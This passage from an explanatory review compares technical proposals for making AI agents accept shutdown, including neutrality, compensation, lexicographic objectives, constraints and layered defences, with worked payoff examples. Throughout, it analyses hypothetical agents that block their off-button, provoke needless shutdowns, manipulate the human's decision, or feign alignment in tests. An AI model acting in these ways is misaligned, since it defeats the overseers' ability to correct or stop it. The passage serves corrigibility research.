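Thorstad argues that POST imposes a high safety tax, because an agent *should* often prefer a longer life in which it can do more good. He compares a neutral agent to someone who refuses to pay taxes. Whether or not this person goes to jail, they will have more money if they haven't paid, so they conclude that they shouldn't pay. They overlook that paying makes jail less likely.

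Thorstad's example is a grid in which a life lasts two steps, or five if the agent presses a button. An ordinary agent presses the button and collects both coins. A DReST agent chooses the two-step life about half the time, and then collects only what it can reach in two steps. Both agents can score 1 on Usefulness, because the measure compares an agent only with others that live equally long. The loss has no upper limit, since the grid could hold any number of extra coins that the agent can reach only in a long life.

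If an agent can collect 100 coins in a long life and 2 in a short one, it averages 51 by choosing each equally often. With two lengths, choosing this way can't lose more than half of what the best policy would collect. With ten lengths, it could lose almost nine-tenths if only the longest is worth much.

The same gap affects how to read the experiments. The trained Llama-3.2-3B took the smaller coin in 564 of its 1,000 tests and still scored 1.000 on Usefulness. On new grids, DReST agents scored higher than ordinary agents on Usefulness, by 11% for PPO and 18% for A2C, but this doesn't mean that they collected more coins in total. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that the expected number of coins would be closer to the usual meaning of "useful". They didn't use it because an agent can do well on that measure only by preferring longer lives, which would violate POST.

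Thornley's theory offers a partial answer, because outside a simple grid a competent agent no longer chooses between lengths at random. But the agent still won't pay to live longer. Suppose that pressing the button costs one coin and raises the chance of the 100-coin life from 10% to 90%. An ordinary agent presses it, raising its average from 11.8 coins to 89.2. A neutral agent doesn't, because pressing leaves it one coin worse off whichever life it gets.

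Part of this loss comes with any solution to the shutdown problem. The robot with three options could raise its expected utility from 5 to 8 by blocking its button, and any design that prevents this gives up those 3 units. The loss is avoidable when people would be happy for the agent to keep running. An employee may work honestly to keep a job, but a neutral agent lacks this motive. An off-switch agent with a good model of its user would work honestly because it would take into account what the user would lose if it had to stop.

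Nobody knows how much performance agents would lose in practice, because Cullen and colleagues have not yet trained agents to satisfy Neutrality+ and measured how much they achieve overall. Thorstad thinks that whether the loss is worth accepting depends on the source and extent of resistance to shutdown. For current models doing ordinary tasks, clear instructions and signed requests remove most of the resistance with little downside, so there is not much reason to accept a large loss in performance. The case for accepting one depends on agents that have learned goals their developers didn't intend, and the shutdown tests on current models did not include any.

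## Whether the proposals can be combined

Developers could combine the proposals in two ways. They could give one agent several motives, for example by making it unsure what people want and also compensating it for shutdown. Or they could use separate safeguards, each meant to work when another fails. Motives in a single agent can interfere with each other because the agent weighs them all in the same decision. Separate safeguards help only if no single mistake defeats them all.

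### Motives that conflict

An agent can't both seek shutdown and be neutral about it. A shutdown-seeking agent will give up one paperclip to make an early shutdown more likely, while a neutral agent will refuse. Thorstad's version of the problem, which lets an agent encourage its own shutdown, only changes how people judge the two agents. The neutral agent still won't give up a paperclip to get itself stopped, unless doing so also improves, by its own standards, a life of the same length.

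Compensation would cancel a desire for shutdown. Suppose an agent values shutdown at 1 and staying on at 0. Adding the compensatory term, 0 − 1 = −1, makes shutdown worth 0 as well, so the agent no longer has any reason to seek it.

A safely interruptible learner ends up acting as if nobody had ever interrupted it, while the robot in the off-switch game treats each press of the switch as evidence that its plan was bad. Which response is right depends on why people interrupted the robot. A warehouse robot should ignore being carried in from the rain, but it should learn from being stopped for crushing boxes. Designers could combine the two proposals by letting interruptions change the robot's beliefs about what people want but not its estimates of how much reward each action brings. They would then have to tell the robot which interruptions were meant as criticism.

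### Adding compensation to uncertainty

Uncertainty and compensation look like a better combination, since uncertainty gives the robot a reason to want the button to work and compensation protects against a wrong goal. The example of the robot with three options can be used to test this. Suppose its task is equally likely to be worth +10 or −10 to the human. If the robot leaves the button alone, the human presses it exactly when the task is bad. Provoking a press raises its probability to 0.9, and the tasks that still go ahead are all good. Blocking lowers the probability to 0.1, so the human stops only a fifth of the bad tasks. Either kind of interference reduces the payoff by 1.

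A robot that is merely uncertain scores these options at their average value to the human:

- Leave: 0.5 × 10 = 5
- Block: 0.5 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 − 1 = 0
- Provoke: 0.1 × 10 − 1 = 0

Now suppose shutdown also gives the robot the score it would expect if nobody pressed the button. If the robot leaves the button alone, an unpressed button means the task is good, so Leave scores 10. The same is true after provocation, so Provoke scores 10 − 1 = 9. After blocking, the task is good in only five-ninths of the cases where the button is unpressed, so Block scores about 0.1.

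The last two rows below are for a robot that is wrongly certain its task is good and expects the human to press the button half the time anyway.

| Robot | Leave | Block | Provoke |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsure | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Unsure, with compensation | 10 | 0.1 | 9 |
| Wrongly certain | 5 | 8 | 0 |
| Wrongly certain, with compensation | 10 | 9 | 9 |

Compensation keeps the overconfident robot from blocking its button, but it also removes most of the unsure robot's reason not to provoke a needless shutdown. Provoking one still loses the human 5 on average, but the robot now counts a loss of only 1, so it would provoke a press for any side benefit worth more than 1.

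The combination can even reward needless shutdowns. Suppose good tasks are equally likely to be worth 5 or 15. Leave still scores 10, but if the robot can get the human to stop every task except those worth 15, it scores 15 minus any utility lost in arranging this. The human's average falls from 5 to 3.75, before subtracting that loss. This is managing the news, with the human's judgement in place of the mechanical arm.

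Giving a robot only part of the compensation is a compromise. At 80%, the overconfident robot scores 9 for Leave and 8.8 for Block, and the unsure robot scores 9 for Leave and 7.2 for Provoke. Both leave the button alone, but the overconfident robot would block it if blocking lowered its score by less than 0.8.

Causal indifference doesn't solve the problem either. When the robot imagines something from outside holding the button up, it learns nothing about the task from the button, so the task is worth 0 on average. The option Leave scores 0 and the other options score −1, so the robot no longer values the human's judgement. If it were only 40% sure that the task was good, it would value continuing at 0.4 × 10 − 0.6 × 10 = −2 and refuse to do the task even after the human had allowed it.

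### Ranking obedience above every task

Another way to combine motives is to rank them instead of adding them up. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon do this in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, which treats shutdown as a special case of a game in which a robot assists a human whose preferences it has to learn. The robot learns from examples of the human's choices and also receives an instruction about shutdown. The paper sets three requirements:

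- If the human has asked for shutdown, blocking it is always worse than another option.
- If the human hasn't, causing it is always worse than another option.
- Preferences about tasks don't depend on preferences about shutdown, or the reverse.

The third requirement means that the value of an outcome is the value of the task plus the value of being on or off. The first two requirements then hold for every task only if the value of being on or off depends on what the human said. For example, the robot could get a fixed bonus for being in the state the human asked for.

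No fixed bonus for accepting shutdown is large enough for every situation. Suppose the robot can gain up to 10 on each task by evading shutdown. A bonus of 11 makes it obey if it has one task left, but with three tasks left it could gain 30 by evading. Designers can't set a limit on the number of tasks in advance. An infinite bonus would always be enough, but infinity plus 3 equals infinity plus 8, so the robot could no longer tell a good way of doing its task from a bad one.

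The paper's solution is a lexicographic utility, under which the robot first compares its options by whether they obey the shutdown instruction and considers the task only to break ties. No amount of task value can then outweigh obedience, but the robot can still do its task well. Such utilities are called non-Archimedean because no number of smaller gains adds up to the larger one.

Designers would have to build this ranking in, because a robot could easily learn it wrongly from examples. If the examples don't record what the human had said about shutdown, the robot learns to prefer whichever state people preferred more often. It then resists shutdown if most examples favour staying on, and causes it if most favour switching off. The paper suggests that the robot learn only the value of the task from examples.

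The incomplete preferences in the title belong to the human, whereas in Thornley's proposal they belong to the agent. Someone who has to choose between two options they can't compare may choose differently each time, and the robot will interpret this as error. A robot with no uncertainty then has no reason to defer. If people can say that they can't compare the options, a robot that represents their preferences with several utility functions can treat the people as rational, and deferring is never worse for the robot.

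The strict ranking works in the paper because the robot directly chooses whether to be on or off. A real robot can only make a successful shutdown more or less likely. If another hour of checks would cut the chance of a failed shutdown from two in a million to one in a million, a robot following a strict ranking would keep checking and never start work. The paper raises this difficulty for the rule "do not kill", which might stop a robot from driving to fetch coffee. According to the paper, shutdown is easier because the instruction is clear and people can prepare for its effects, for instance by having a pilot ready to take over from an autopilot.

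The model is more seriously limited because it takes the human's instruction as given. A robot that is certain its task is good could talk the human out of asking for shutdown and then obey perfectly. Before any instruction arrives, the robot still scores 5 for Leave and 8 for Block. The paper leaves decisions over time to future work.

### Five objectives in order

Aran Nayebi's *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* also ranks objectives, but covers more of what an agent does before anyone asks it to stop. The agent has five:

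1. Wait for approval before acting.
2. Leave the chance that the off-switch works unchanged.
3. Say only true things.
4. Avoid actions that greatly change what it could achieve later.
5. Do the task.

The agent adds the five scores, weighted so that the earlier objectives dominate. Finite weights are enough for a single decision because the task's value is bounded. Suppose that value lies between −10 and 10, and any irreversible action loses at least 0.5 on the fourth objective. Weights of 73, 43, 42, 41 and 1 then satisfy Nayebi's conditions. Acting without approval loses 2 × 73 = 146 on the first objective, while the most the agent could gain in return is 84 on truthfulness, 41 on impact and 20 on the task, a total of 145.

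Nayebi proves that such an agent always waits for approval, leaves the switch alone, tells the truth and does as well on the task as these rules allow. The proof covers the off-switch game in which the human and the assistant know different things, and holds no matter how often the human makes mistakes. The agent's obedience no longer depends on its uncertainty, so a confident robot no longer has a reason to bypass its supervisor. However, the agent also waits when waiting is worse for the human. In Garber and colleagues' file-deletion example, an assistant that always asks gets an average payoff of 1, compared with 7/4 under the best plan.

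Obedience alone doesn't guarantee that the human benefits. Nayebi shows that an agent can be corrigible but harmful, or beneficial but not corrigible. To guarantee a benefit of at least zero in a single decision, Nayebi adds Carey and Everitt's vigilance and caution as assumptions. The truthfulness objective doesn't secure vigilance, because an agent can get the maximum score on it by saying nothing. The second objective also falls short, because it penalises any change in the chance that the switch works, which discourages the agent from repairing a faulty switch as well as from breaking a good one.

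A learned version of the agent will make errors. In the example above, if its learned total is never off by more than 0.01 and it plans perfectly, it has at most about a 12% chance of breaking a safety rule. That is a demanding standard, since the total can vary by more than 300. Wider gaps between the weights would allow larger errors.

The guarantee for agents that make many decisions covers only those that value a reward one step away at less than a tenth of the same reward now. It requires the margin protecting the fourth objective to exceed 2Mγ/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount on each later step and M is the sum of the weights, with the task's weight multiplied by its limit. The margin is always smaller than the fourth weight, and the rules for the weights make M more than 4.5 times that weight. So 9γ/(1 − γ) must be less than 1, which puts γ below 0.1. Nayebi suggests widening the gaps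 for more patient agents, but that also raises M, so it can't lift this limit. The matching guarantee of benefit to the human is even narrower, because it requires the agent to achieve the highest possible task value in every round and make no errors.

To cover subagents, Nayebi has every new agent inherit the same five objectives. If an attacker rewrites those objectives, no general test can determine whether the altered agent will ever misbehave. The proof uses an agent that misbehaves only if a given computer program eventually stops, so a test for misbehaviour would solve the halting problem, which is impossible. It is feasible, however, to check for misbehaviour over a limited number of steps. Nayebi also acknowledges that measures of honesty and impact suited to short chats will need much richer data to work for agents that use tools for hours.

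### Requiring obedience, vigilance and caution outright

A third option is to make the safety conditions constraints, so that the agent can't sacrifice them for other goals. Carey and Everitt propose an algorithm that picks the policy with the highest task reward among those that meet all three of their conditions. If any such policy exists, the one chosen is shutdown instructable by definition.

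The constraints address the manipulation that both kinds of indifference allow. The algorithm rejects any policy under which the human sometimes fails to ask for a shutdown they need, however large the bonus for manipulating them.

The robot with three options also behaves well if every press it would block is one the human needs. The vigilance constraint rules out Block, which would have scored 8. The constraints allow Provoke if shutdown is harmless, but Provoke scores 0 and Leave scores 5, so the robot chooses Leave. It still has a reason not to cause a needless shutdown because it has a plain task reward and no compensation.

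The constraints are difficult to check because vigilance and caution both depend on the human's true utility function. An algorithm that needs this function does not protect against getting it wrong.

Carey and Everitt suggest approximating the constraints with other methods. AI advisers could debate a plan in front of the human, or the agent could learn to explain the consequences of its plans. Indifference could remove some of the agent's motive for lying, and tools that examine its internal workings could help detect lies. For caution, designers could penalise large or irreversible effects without knowing exactly what the human values. But the proof requires vigilance to be certain, and an agent that maximises reward within an approximate constraint has a reason to choose the policies that the approximation wrongly allows.

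### Three lines of defence

The proposals can be layered without a single formula that balances every motive. Thornley offers POST as a third line of defence, behind full alignment and a trained aversion to resisting shutdown, and gives four reasons why the first two might fail. Developers might reward the wrong behaviour. The agent might learn the wrong lesson from the right rewards. Developers can't check what the agent has learned. The agent might also start working against the developers partway through training.

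How much a third line of defence adds depends on whether it fails for the same reasons as the first two. In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) compare a single safety technique that fails 1% of the time with ten that each fail 10% of the time. If the ten fail independently, the chance that all ten fail is one in ten billion. If they always fail together, the chance is 10%, which is worse than the single technique's 1%.

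Because POST is simpler, developers should be less likely to reward the wrong behaviour or teach the wrong lesson. But an agent working against its developers could pretend to choose at random, just as it could pretend to be aligned. Suppose each of the three lines of defence fails 10% of the time. If the failures are independent, all three fail together in 0.1% of cases. If half of each line's failures come from the same deceptive agents, all three fail together in just over 5% of cases, about fifty times as often.

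The second and third lines do support each other. POST is weakest where resisting shutdown happens to benefit the agent, and even the weak aversion that Thornley recommends would make such cases rarer. Suppose blocking the button gives the three-option robot a side benefit of 0.5 instead of costing it 1. The aversion needed to stop it is:

| Value of the task | Plain robot | Neutral robot |
|---|---|---|
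| 10 | More than 4.5 | More than 0.5 |
| 1,000 | More than 400.5 | More than 0.5 |

If a robot is averse to resisting shutdown but not neutral about being shut down, its aversion has to outweigh everything it could gain by staying on. A neutral robot doesn't count that gain, so its aversion only has to outweigh any other benefit of resisting. This is a strong argument for training both neutrality and aversion, because developers are more likely to achieve a weak aversion than one that holds against any incentive.

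The first and third lines fit together less well. If full alignment would have worked without POST, adding POST only makes the agent less useful and more reckless. Dung and Mai suggest keeping POST in reserve and switching to it if resistance to shutdown becomes a major problem. Developers would then accept the loss of performance only if they needed to. But they would have to notice the resistance while they could still replace the resisting agents.

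### Indifference as a layer

Designers can add indifference to an agent that already has a goal. Holtman calls the correction to the agent's reward a "safety layer" for any agent that maximises utility, and Hudson's change of goal also works with any starting goal. Either could back up an attempt at full alignment by protecting people if the agent learned the wrong goal, as compensation does in the case of the overconfident robot.

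Like POST, this layer has a drawback even when the first line of defense works. An aligned agent with full compensation loses most of its reason to avoid a needless shutdown, as the unsure robot did. Holtman's correction is also in the same reward function as the agent's goal, so an attacker who can rewrite that function can remove both. Holtman proves that the correction works in a large set of settings without hostile forces, but leaves open how an agent could fail gracefully after a successful attack.

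Utility indifference would add little as a backup to POST, because both make the agent ignore the chance that the button will be pressed. Both therefore fail when blocking the button brings a side benefit. With a benefit of 0.5, the utility-indifferent robot scores 10.5 for blocking the button and 10 for leaving it alone. A weak aversion to blocking would stop this robot, just as it stops the neutral robot, so either proposal would combine better with trained aversion than with the other.

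### Shutdown-seeking agents as an alarm

A goal of seeking shutdown can't serve as a backup to another goal in the same way, because the agent would act on it all the time. Goldstein and Robinson also warn that a second goal would give the agent more reason to defend itself before a temporary shutdown.

Developers could instead put the goal of shutting down in a separate agent, by training one copy of a model to do useful work and another to seek shutdown behind a barrier. If the second copy got through the barrier and switched itself off, developers would have reason to suspect that the first had the same dangerous ability. One of Goldstein and Robinson's barriers is an order not to shut down, so the agent can reach its goal only by learning to disobey. If it broke this order, developers would know that the working copy might also be able to disobey.

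This alarm could detect problems that POST and indifference can't, since neither is meant to reveal what an agent is able to do. But it works only if the second copy really wants to be shut down. Goldstein and Robinson list two failures their proposal doesn't help with: an agent that behaves well in tests so that people will release it, and an agent whose desires change on their own. In either case, the copy might stay on even though it could get past the barrier, and developers would be wrongly reassured. The second copy's training might also leave it less capable than the working one.

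### A switch outside the agent

Dung and Mai compare only methods that shape the AI itself, and find that many of them can fail in the same ways. They leave out controls such as monitoring, but consider these controls promising as additional layers because they work so differently from those methods. A hard-coded override is such a control because it can stop an agent regardless of its beliefs or preferences.

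A hard-coded override and utility indifference can cover each other's main weakness. Carey's hard-coded robot shut down even with a sign error in its reward, but it took a route with no button when it could. Compensation based on what the robot would expect from avoiding the button removes its reason to take that route, as long as the route offers no benefit of its own. The override stops the robot after a press even if a mistake in its shutdown goal would have kept it running. Both could still fail if the robot wrongly believed that the route without a button was slightly better for its task.
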